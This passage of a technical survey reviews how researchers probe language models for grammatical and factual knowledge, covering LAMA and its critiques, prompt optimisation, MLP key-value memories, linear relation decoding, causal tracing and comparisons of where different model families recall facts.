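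It is less certain that this information is about grammar itself. Inserting, deleting or shuffling words usually makes at least one word very unexpected, and so does a wrong verb form. Averaging over the sentence reduces the effect of that word, but the hidden state at the full stop might still reflect it. An implausible word such as *battle* would be less unexpected, so the probe's weaker results on plausibility don't rule this out. Comparing the probe's results with the probability of the least probable word in each sentence would be a useful control. Wang and colleagues also didn't alter the hidden states along the probe's direction, so it isn't known whether the models use this information to predict words.

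### The pattern across 337 articles

The systematic review by Graichen and colleagues collects more than 3,000 results, including BLiMP scores from 25 articles. The average BLiMP score is 72%, and the best model matches or exceeds people in seven of the 11 categories the review compares.

On BLiMP, models do better on formal syntax than on grammar that depends on meaning. The median score is above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for six other categories, including islands, quantifiers, and words like *ever* that usually need a negative context. The same models tend to score highest in every category, which suggests that models differ more in some general ability than in their grasp of particular rules. Outside BLiMP, the division between formal syntax and meaning is less clear. Agreement and parts of speech are still easier than average, and negation is still harder, but models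 do better on coreference than on tests of hierarchical structure, which is considered formal syntax.

Probing studies show no such division. Of the 147 that Graichen and colleagues checked, 85% report recovering syntactic information, with no substantial differences between phenomena. They see this as further support for Agarwal and colleagues' view that successful probing is a poor measure of how well a model represents or uses syntax. However, the review classifies each study's results only as positive, mixed or negative, so probes could be much more accurate on some phenomena than on others and still count as successful on all of them. Studies with positive results are also easier to publish, as Graichen and colleagues point out, so the 85% may be too high.

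The evidence relies heavily on BERT and comes mostly from English, which is the only language in 69% of the articles and one of the languages in 91%. Models also do worse in languages with fewer digital resources. Accuracy falls by about seven percentage points with each step down a scale that ranks languages by these resources, so the good results for English can't be assumed to hold for other languages. Few of the studies intervene on a model, so most of this literature can show that syntactic information is present or that a model's choices are grammatical, but not that the information explains the choices.

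## Reading facts from prompts and hidden states

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built a test called LAMA from thousands of incomplete sentences such as *Dante was born in*. They proposed that a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing object. Critics soon showed that a model can often do this by guessing. Later work found correct answers in models' hidden states that the models almost never give.

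### Facts as fill-in-the-blank sentences

For most relations, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template, such as *[subject] was born in [object]*, inserted a subject and masked the object. The model then ranked about 21,000 candidate words. Each answer had to be a single token, which excluded names like *New York*. An answer counted as correct only if the right word ranked first, and the scores are given as percentages.

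| Source | Content | Facts | Most common answer | Comparison system | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Births and deaths | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 41 relations from the database Wikidata | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | Common sense, such as *ravens can fly* | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | General questions | 305 | – | 37.5 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

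The fourth column shows the score from always giving each relation's most common answer. For Google-RE and T-REx, the comparison system is a program that extracts facts from text. It received sentences that state the facts, plus generous help with matching names. For SQuAD, the comparison is with a trained question-answering system that searches for relevant articles.

BERT-large roughly matched the extraction program, so Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models might one day replace knowledge bases, the databases of facts that software builds from text. That is a modest standard, since the program found only about a third of the T-REx facts. BERT-large also scored only ten points higher on T-REx than always guessing the most common answer, although it reached 74.5% on the two relations about capitals.

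Unlike the classifiers in earlier sections, LAMA and BLiMP need no training data. LAMA takes its answers from BERT's own output step, so it detects only information that reaches the output. The results also depend on the wording of the template. Another template might work better, so Petroni and colleagues considered their scores a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge.

Correct answers set a lower bound on what a model knows only if they come from knowledge, and their own analysis gave some reason to doubt that they do. BERT-large did better when the object was common in its training text, but not when the subject was. Its wrong answers were also usually of the right type. For example, it named IBM instead of Oracle as the developer of the software package JDK.

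### Guessing from names and templates

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) noticed in *E-BERT* that BERT-base gave the correct native language, French, for the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To measure how much guessing from names helps, they removed questions with revealing names. One filter deleted questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, as with *Apple Watch* and *Apple*, which removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. The other filter asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name is common in, and deleted the question if the correct answer was among BERT's top three predictions.

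On Google-RE and T-REx together, BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received a vector learned from Wikipedia in place of each subject's name. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. The deleted questions were therefore easier for a model with access to the names, but not in general. A correct answer is good evidence that a model has stored a fact only when the name would not have suggested that answer.

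The template can also suggest an answer. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second dataset with the same 41 relations as T-REx, but with every answer equally common within its relation. The five most common correct answers per relation cover 48% of the questions in LAMA, but only 8% in the new dataset. BERT-large still gave its five most frequent answers to 52% of the questions in the new dataset, compared with 58% in LAMA, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

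Cao and colleagues then masked the subject as well, leaving only *[blank] was born in [blank]*. For more than half of the relations, the resulting distribution of answers correlated above 0.6 with the distribution for complete questions. They also found that some templates scored well because the answers they tended to produce happened to match the common answers in the test. On questions about where people worked, *x was born in y* scored 40% for this reason, while *x used to work in y* scored 11%.

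They describe BERT's method as guided guessing, in which the template determines the likely answers and the subject has moderate influence. This may understate the subject's role. Always giving the most common answer would score only 1.7% on the new dataset, so BERT's 16.5% must depend heavily on the subject, though some of that could come from names that hint at the answer. The new dataset also gives more weight to rare answers, and part of the drop may come from facts BERT never learned.

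Adding ten solved examples to each question raised BERT-large's LAMA score from 30.4% to 36.2%. However, among candidates of the right type, such as cities, the correct answer rose in rank in 33% of cases and fell in 31%. The examples helped BERT find the right type of answer, but hardly helped it choose among answers of that type.

### Prompts that learn answers

If LAMA's scores are a lower bound, better prompts should raise them. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the template's words with vectors that training can adjust freely. They called the method OptiPrompt. In its simplest form, five vectors stand between the subject and the mask, and training on a set $D_r$ of facts for relation *r* minimises:

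$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(s,o) \in D_r} \log P(o \mid t_r(s))$$

Here $t_r(s)$ is the prompt with subject *s* inserted, and *o* is the correct object. BERT's weights stay frozen, so for BERT-base training changes only 5 × 768 = 3,840 numbers per relation. Training raised BERT-base's T-REx score from 31.1% to 48.6% when it started from the handwritten templates, which worked slightly better than starting from random vectors.

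Zhong and colleagues showed that training facts can often help a probe guess the test answers, even though none of those facts appeared in the test. Earlier researchers had assumed they couldn't, because knowing Dante's birthplace doesn't help predict John Donne's. A simple classifier that counts which words in a subject's name go with which answers scored 24.6% on the test without any language model. For example, it could learn that organisations with *football* in their names belong to FIFA. Always answering *Antarctica* would be right for 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on.

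When its prompts were trained on a BERT with random weights, which contains no facts, OptiPrompt still answered 19.9% of a slightly reduced test set correctly, compared with 50.8% for the trained BERT. Like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, this comparison shows how much a method can learn by itself.

AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for real words to put in the prompt, scored zero on the random network, but its prompts can still bias a trained model's answers. With one of them, the trained BERT gave *bishop* as the position held by every person in the test. Even inserting *a* before the blank in a handwritten template raised the share of *bishop* answers from 9.5% to 50.9%.

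To separate recall from learning, Zhong and colleagues divided the test facts. They called a fact easy if the word-counting classifier could predict it, or if a BERT could do so after they had randomised either all its weights or only its word vectors and then fine-tuned it on the training facts. The rest were hard. These are BERT-base's scores in percent:

| Facts | Number of facts | Handwritten prompts | Handwritten prompts plus paraphrases | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
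|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10,546 | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard | 23,493 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All | 34,039 | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt's advantage over handwritten prompts almost disappears on hard facts, but OptiPrompt still leads them by 8.7 points. OptiPrompt therefore seems to be better at both retrieving facts and learning answers. Zhong and colleagues caution that other regularities in the training data might also predict some of the hard facts. A later survey, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), still treats whether optimised prompts add knowledge as an open question.

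### What survives of the LAMA result

BERT's score of 24.3% on hard facts with handwritten prompts is the best evidence in these studies that it stores facts, because nobody trained the prompts and simpler models failed on the same questions. But the hard set still includes questions that give away the answer, such as *Apple Store Online is owned by Apple*. Poerner and colleagues' filters would remove that question, though they leave common answers in place. On their filtered version of T-REx, handwritten prompts score 21.8%, less than the 23.8% for always giving each relation's most common answer. None of these tests completely removes both revealing names and common answers.

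The average also hides large differences between relations. For capitals, BERT-base scored 68% with handwritten templates, while the word-counting classifier scored 0.3%, so BERT must have learned many of these facts. For places of birth, BERT scored 77% on the easy facts but only 14% on the hard ones. BERT therefore stores some facts, but its LAMA score does not measure how many, and may not even be a lower bound.

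A model that knows a fact should also give the same answer when the question is reworded. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists studies that found inconsistent answers to paraphrased questions and problems with negated ones. Petroni and colleagues' definition requires only one correct completion, so a model can meet it and still fail in these ways.

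### MLP sublayers as key–value memories

Prompts test a model's answers but don't show how it produces them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, looked for stored information in the MLP sublayers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a typical Transformer layer. Leaving out constant terms, they wrote the sublayer's output for an input vector *x* as a sum:

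$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each key $k_i$ is a vector of weights from the sublayer's first matrix, and each value $v_i$ is a vector of weights from the second. The function *f* turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose *x* is (2,1) and there are two keys, (1,0) and (−1,1). Their dot products with *x* are 2 and −1, and *f* turns the −1 into 0. The output is therefore $2v_1$, because only the first key matched the input.

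This only rewrites the calculation, and it applies equally to a network with random weights. Experiments are needed to show whether keys match recognisable patterns and values favour suitable words. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys per layer. They picked ten keys at random from each layer and found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students then described any pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25.

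The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and 3.6 per key on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to text ending in *substitutes*. From layer 10 on, more patterns concerned meaning, such as a key in layer 16 that responded to text about television programmes.

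To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues passed each one through the model's output step and noted the word that scored highest. They compared it with the word that followed the sentence beginning that most strongly activated the value's key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but matched for up to 3.5% of keys in higher layers. Random guessing among roughly 270,000 words would match only 0.0004% of the time. For one value in layer 15, the highest-scoring word was *part*, which came next in 92% of the 50 sentence beginnings that most strongly activated its key, including one that ended in *owing in large*.

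The annotation lacks an important control, which is to annotate the top examples for random directions and see how much of the result is specific to keys. The 25 sentence beginnings closest to any direction in the space of hidden states are likely to resemble one another, even if random sentences would rarely share a pattern, as Geva and colleagues argue. Each key also had only one annotator, and a key's strongest activations may not be typical of the rest. However, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these sublayers are nearly as interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

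Even if each key matches a pattern, each fact may not have its own key and value. Geva and colleagues' examples are phrases and topics, not facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word of the layer's total output was not the top word of any single value. A model could therefore recall a fact without storing it in any one place, and finding where it is stored requires tracing or editing the model.

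### Reading a relation with one matrix

If MLP sublayers add information about *Miles Davis* to the hidden state of his name, later layers still have to select the part that the prompt asks for. After *Miles Davis plays the*, they need his instrument rather than his birthplace. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations, a single matrix *W* and vector *b* approximate this step:

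$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here *s* is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name in a middle layer, and *o* is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts *trumpet*. The same *W* and *b* have to work for every musician.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated *W* from the model instead of training it as a probe. They measured how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly, and averaged the results over eight examples. For example, at *s* = 3, the function *s*² has the value 9 and a slope of 6, which gives the approximation 6*s* − 9. This is nearly exact at 3.1 (9.6 instead of 9.61) but poor at 5 (21 instead of 25). Similarly, the approximation of the model's calculation works for new subjects only if that calculation is close to linear across all of them. In practice the approximation underestimated the changes in *o*, so Hernandez and colleagues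 also multiplied *W* by a constant.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested whether a linear function of the subject's middle-layer state could approximate the predictions of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The tests covered 47 relations, including facts, common sense, grammar and social stereotypes, and used only examples that GPT-J answered correctly. For 48% of the relations, the approximation predicted the same first token as the full model for most subjects. Accuracy was low when the function used the subject's starting vector instead, so the earlier layers must add information that the name alone doesn't provide.

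The method failed for some relations even when the model recalled the facts correctly. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Relations whose answers are people or companies were the hardest, perhaps because one layer can't linearly encode so many possible answers.

To test whether the approximation describes something the model uses, Hernandez and colleagues ran it in reverse. They calculated what to add to the hidden state for *Miles Davis* so that the output would become that for the guitarist Cat Stevens:

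$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

For relations that the approximation captured well, GPT-J usually predicted *guitar* after the edit. In the cases shown in detail, the edit worked about as well as inserting the other musician's actual hidden state. This is causal evidence about the hidden state, but successful edits don't prove the approximation is accurate. For almost all relations, edits succeeded more often than the approximation matched the model's predictions.

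Because *W* and *b* are the same for all musicians, they can't contain the link between Davis and the trumpet, so *s* must already contain it. The information is therefore present at the subject's name by the middle layers, but this doesn't show which weights put it there.

Training frequency may partly explain why only some relations are linear. Merullo and colleagues (2025) counted how often subjects and objects occur together in the training text of GPT-J and of OLMo, a model with openly available training data. They report that linear encodings form consistently once a relation's subjects and objects occur together about one to two thousand times on average, whatever the stage of training. This suggests a different reason for the failure on chief executives, since most companies rarely appear in text next to their chief executive's name. However, the evidence is correlational, and some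 relations below the threshold were also linear.

### Estimating how much a model knows about an entity

A hidden state may also show how many facts about an entity a model can recall, even if it isn't clear which ones. Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a simple probe on the hidden states for entity names to predict what share of common questions about each entity the model would answer correctly. The probe's estimates correlated with the model's actual accuracy and with the accuracy of longer texts the model wrote about the entity. They also changed accordingly when further training gave the model new knowledge.

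Such a probe could help decide when a model should look something up before answering. Its result is best understood as an estimate of how reliable the model will be on a subject, because the probe does not read any particular fact. This estimate is weaker evidence than a correct answer about that subject. Part of what the probe detects may be fame, since famous people appear often in training text and models tend to answer more questions about them correctly.

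### Answers that a model encodes but rarely gives

Hernandez and colleagues also found that a model's hidden states can contain a fact that is missing from its output. They repeated a falsehood such as *The capital city of England is Oslo* and had GPT-J complete the sentence again. GPT-J would have answered correctly without the repeated falsehood, but with it, the correct answer was the top prediction only 2% of the time. When they applied the matrix for the relation to the hidden state at the last mention of *England*, the correct answer came first in 54% of cases. The context had therefore overridden the fact without removing it from the hidden state.

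Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge in ordinary questions, with no attempt to mislead the model. They define knowledge of a question *q* by comparing every correct answer *a* with every incorrect answer *a′*:

$$K(q) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, a') \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[ S(q,a) > S(q,a') \right]$$

Ω is the set of all such pairs, and *S* is a score for an answer. With two correct wordings and three wrong answers, there are six pairs. If the correct answer has the higher score in five of them, *K* is 5/6, or about 0.83. Gekhman and colleagues calculated *K* both with scores based on the model's output probabilities and with scores from a probe on its hidden states. Knowledge is hidden if *K* is higher with the probe's scores.

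In three open models, the probe's figure was on average 40% higher than the figure from the outputs. In some cases, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Such a fact counts as perfectly known under Gekhman and colleagues' definition but as unknown under Petroni and colleagues' definition.

The difference arises partly because the probe receives each candidate answer along with the question, as in a multiple-choice test, whereas the model has to produce the answer itself. The probe was also trained on labelled answers, while scores based on output probabilities need no such training. Zhong and colleagues showed that regularities in one set of facts can help to predict others, so some of the gap may come from the probe's training. Training the same probe on a network with random weights would show how much.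 Even if most of the gap remained, that would show only that the information can be decoded, not that the model can use it to answer the question.

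## Tracing where a fact is recalled

Hernandez and colleagues showed that a subject's hidden state can already contain facts about it by the middle layers, but not which parts of the model put them there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for those parts with causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They damaged the input so that the model no longer gave the right answer, restored one hidden state at a time, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. This experiment is the main evidence for the claim that GPT-style models recall facts in middle-layer MLP sublayers.

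### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing runs a model on the same prompt under three conditions. Meng and colleagues use the example *The Space Needle is in downtown*, which should continue with *Seattle*.

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its hidden states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. The words *is in downtown* stay intact, so the next word should still be a place, but the model has little information about which landmark the prompt is about. The restoration run starts with the same noise, but the researchers replace the hidden state at one token position and one layer with the one saved from the clean run, and the later layers continue from there.

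The total effect is the probability that the noise removes from the right answer *o*. The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability that comes back when the researchers restore that state:

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o) \qquad\qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Suppose *Seattle* has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run, and 0.35 after one state is restored. The total effect is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, and the indirect effect of that state is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. Restoring a single vector recovers a little over half of the probability that the noise removed. Repeating the restoration for every position and layer produces a map of the indirect effects. Finlayson and colleagues used the same family of methods to study verb agreement, but they measured relative changes, so their indirect effects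 are on a different scale.

A large indirect effect means that a state carries enough information for the rest of the network to produce the answer. The fact may have been retrieved in any earlier layer, not just the one directly below that state, because a hidden state includes everything the earlier layers have added.

### The early site and the late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. GPT-2 XL is the largest version of GPT-2, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and they report the average drop, called the total effect, as 18.6 percentage points.

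Two regions of the map had large indirect effects. The late site, at the last token of the prompt in the top layers, was expected because the model makes its prediction from that position. The early site, which nobody had reported before, is at the last token of the subject (*Needle* in the example) in the middle layers.

Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of the MLP and attention sublayers separately. Restoring a single sublayer's output had almost no effect, so they restored outputs from ten consecutive layers at a time.

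| What they restored | Position | Layers | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Subject's last token | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs | Subject's last token | Ten around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs | Subject's last token | Ten | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs | Prompt's last token | Ten around layer 32 | 8.0 |

The last figure follows from the probabilities in their appendix. According to the same appendix, restoring the state at layer 15 raised the probability to 15.0%, which would be an effect of about 6.5 points instead of 8.7. The early site is clear with either figure.

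Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP sublayers matter because of what they compute. They restored a hidden state at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values, so the restored state could not change them. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this difference. A clean low-layer state therefore helps only if the middle MLP sublayers can process it, while a state from above those sublayers no longer needs that processing.

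From these results, they inferred that each middle MLP sublayer receives a vector that identifies the subject and adds properties of the subject that the model has memorised. On this account, the additions accumulate over several layers, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. This fits the view of MLP sublayers as key–value memories. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP sublayers could store any fact equally well.

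The experiment supports the first part of this account better than the conjecture. It shows that the middle MLP sublayers are together essential at the subject's last token. But each window covers about a fifth of the network, so the experiment can't assign a fact to a single layer. These layers may also help identify which subject the prompt names. If only the starting vector of *Needle* is restored, *Space* is still noisy, and the model has to combine the two words before it can recall anything about the subject. The frozen outputs also lack the right information about the subject and add wrong information, so the freezing test may exaggerate how much the MLP sublayers matter.

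Some facts were exceptions to the average pattern over 1,000 facts. For *Windows Media Player*, the decisive state was at *Windows* rather than at the last token. For the headquarters of *Mitsubishi Electric*, the word *Electric* made little difference. The overall pattern appeared in other models, from a GPT-2 with 334 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, although the peaks were at different layers.

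### From subject to answer in three stages

Causal tracing shows which states carry useful information but not how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this by blocking parts of the computation. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and about 1,200 for GPT-J. Their account has three stages:

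1. Early MLP sublayers enrich the hidden state at the subject's last token with many facts about the subject.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention at the last position uses the relation to extract the right fact from the subject's state.

For the first stage, they passed the subject's hidden state through the model's output step and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For *Iron Man*, these included *Marvel*, *Avenger*, *armor* and *Stark* at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. They then measured what share of the 50 appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, and was much higher at the subject's last token than at the other positions they checked.

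Setting the MLP outputs at that position to zero for ten consecutive early layers lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. However, the measure counts related words, not all of which are facts about the subject. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, includes *Jakarta* but also *Thailand* and *Bangkok*.

The evidence for the second stage comes from attention knockout, which sets the attention weight between two positions to zero so that the later position receives nothing directly from the earlier one in that layer. Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the words outside the subject, over nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. At the most sensitive layers, this reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced it by up to 60%, but at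 higher layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation in earlier layers and about the subject in later ones. This order was the same whether the subject came before or after the relation in the prompt.

To test the third stage, they looked at what attention adds to the last position. They counted an extraction whenever the highest-scoring token of that addition was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP sublayers. Blocking attention lowered the rate:

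| Positions available to the last position | Prompts with an extraction by attention |
|---|---|
| All | 68.2% |
| The subject's last token and the last position itself | 44.4% |
| The subject only | 31.5% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% |

Attention raises the answer's rank rather than just copying the top entry from the subject's state. When attention extracted the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that state and first in what attention added. Extraction, the third stage, also depends on enrichment, the first. When Geva and colleagues fed attention the subject's states from early layers, before enrichment, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

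Geva and colleagues acknowledge that, in their knockout experiments, blocking a link in some layers doesn't remove information that has already passed through it or through other positions. In *Beats Music is owned by*, the tokens of *is owned by* can attend to *Beats Music*, so blocking those tokens may also remove information about the subject. Blocking the subject leaves the information those tokens have already received. This could explain some of the extractions that remain in the last row of the table.

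The account also changes the answer to where facts are stored, because it suggests that attention may hold part of the association between a subject and an answer as well as move it. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head, examined without any input text, linked the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network. The figures are approximate because the method applies the head's weights to starting vectors instead of the hidden states the head normally receives.

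### Recall as a sum of contributions

In the three-stage account, the relation works like a search query. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that the relation also promotes answers directly. They studied Pythia-2.8b, a GPT-style model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a small set of handwritten prompts such as *Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of*.

Their method uses the fact that each layer adds its output to the hidden state. The final state at the last position is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs *c* of all the attention heads and MLP sublayers at that position. Apart from a rescaling step, the output step is linear, so the score of a word *o* is also a sum:

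$$\text{score}(o) \approx \sum_c u_o \cdot c$$

Here $u_o$ is the vector that the output step uses for the word *o*. Each term shows how much one component directly raises or lowers that word's score. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues could also split a head's contribution into a part from the subject tokens and a part from the relation tokens.

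Chughtai and colleagues defined a subject head as one whose average contribution to the right answer is more than ten times larger from the subject than from the relation, and a relation head as one with the reverse ratio. Subject heads promote the subject's properties, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. One head still promoted *basketball* when the prompt was about Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads promote many possible answers to the relation, such as countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLP sublayers at the last position also promote many answers of the right type.

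Invented scores show how these contributions can produce an answer that neither source favours by itself:

| | *Italy* | *Rome* | *Spain* |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject, *Colosseum* | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| From the relation, *country* | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The subject alone would give *Rome* and the relation alone would give *Spain*, but their sum gives *Italy*. In the real model, wrong answers of both kinds often rank high, as this account predicts. This account also suggests a mechanism for the template-driven guessing that Cao and colleagues found in BERT.

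Causal tracing would largely miss the relation's contribution to recall. It adds noise only to the subject, so the relation still promotes its answers in the corrupted run, and the indirect effect is calculated by subtracting the answer's probability in that run. A map of indirect effects therefore shows how the model uses the subject.

The two sources are less separate than the names of the heads suggest. In a prompt like the one about the Colosseum, the relation's tokens come after the subject and can already contain information about it, as Chughtai and colleagues observed in mixed heads. They also report preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Their method measures only a component's direct contribution to the output, so it misses components that act through later ones. They counted the model as correct if the right answer was among its top ten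 predictions, although the right answer usually ranked first.

### A two-step question in a production model

Some questions require a model to combine two facts. To complete *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is*, a model could recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, completes this prompt.

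The researchers first built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replace the neurons of the MLP sublayers. Like the latents of a sparse autoencoder, these features are inactive most of the time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they computed how strongly each active feature affects other features and the output, then grouped features with similar meanings. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word *capital* activated a group that promotes names of capitals. This group and the Texas group together promoted *Austin*. The graph also contained a path to *Austin* that bypassed the Texas features.

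Because the graph describes the copy, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals left the Texas features largely unchanged, but the model no longer answered with a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered *Sacramento*.

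The last result is good evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer, because a model that relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't be expected to name California's capital. Texas and the request for a capital also combine in a way that resembles the sums in Pythia. But the trace covers one prompt, which the researchers selected because the method worked on it. They report that the method gave useful insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The copy also reuses the original model's attention weights, so the graph doesn't explain how attention selects the information it moves.

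### Do other model families recall facts in the same place?

The evidence for the early site comes from GPT-2 XL and similar models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models from four families, using 100 facts that each model completed correctly. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had the largest effect. Early attention had a much larger effect in Qwen models than in the other families. The DeepSeek models resembled the models they were built on, which were Llama in one case and Qwen in the others.

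A second test suggested a different conclusion. Choe and colleagues restored a hidden state but kept the output of one component at its corrupted value, as in the freezing test on GPT-2 XL. For each component, they chose the layers where its effects were most concentrated. The last two columns show how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Early component with the main effect when restored | Attention corrupted | MLP corrupted |
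|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MLP | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, the MLP sublayers matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues consider the test unsuitable for attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. In a third experiment, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. Zeroing early attention lowered this count substantially in Qwen and the Qwen-based DeepSeek model, as expected from the first test.

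Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention layers. Their experiments show that early attention is important in these models, but storage is only one possible reason. Attention in the first few layers also combines the tokens of a name, and later MLP sublayers need the combined name to look up a fact. Deleting early attention would therefore impair recall even if the facts were stored elsewhere. When Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with one-token subjects, which need no combining, Qwen's early attention still stood out. This weakens the alternative explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a token can attend to itself. Restoring the output of attention may therefore also restore the identity of a one-token subject.

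The division by family also has exceptions. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and in Llama-3.2-3B the zeroing test pointed to attention instead of MLP sublayers. Choe and colleagues compared MLP sublayer size, the number and type of attention heads, and the vocabulary, but none of these consistently explained where the effects were.

### Models that fill in masks

All these models process text from left to right, which might explain why the subject's last token matters so much, since it is the first position with access to the whole name. In masked diffusion models, by contrast, every position can attend to every other. These models start with a row of masks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced two of them, LLaDA and Dream, and compared them with left-to-right models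 of similar size, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Dream and Qwen2.5-7B make an especially close comparison because Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights.

The noise hurts some models more than others, so Park and Jo divided each indirect effect by the total effect. For the Space Needle example, this gives 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%. In all four models, the main early effect was in the MLP sublayers at the subject's last token, in the early to middle layers. Qwen and Dream also had a smaller effect in early attention. This difference is similar to the one Choe and colleagues found but milder, which weakens the claim that Qwen recalls facts mainly through attention.

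The peaks in the diffusion models were lower and more spread out, even when Park and Jo compared facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence. They infer that recall is more distributed in these models. The shared location is more surprising, because in LLaDA the first token of a name can also gather information from the tokens after it. Left-to-right processing may favour the last token, but it can't be the only reason for the early site. LLaDA is better evidence for this than Dream, which may have inherited the location from Qwen.

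### The same fact in different words

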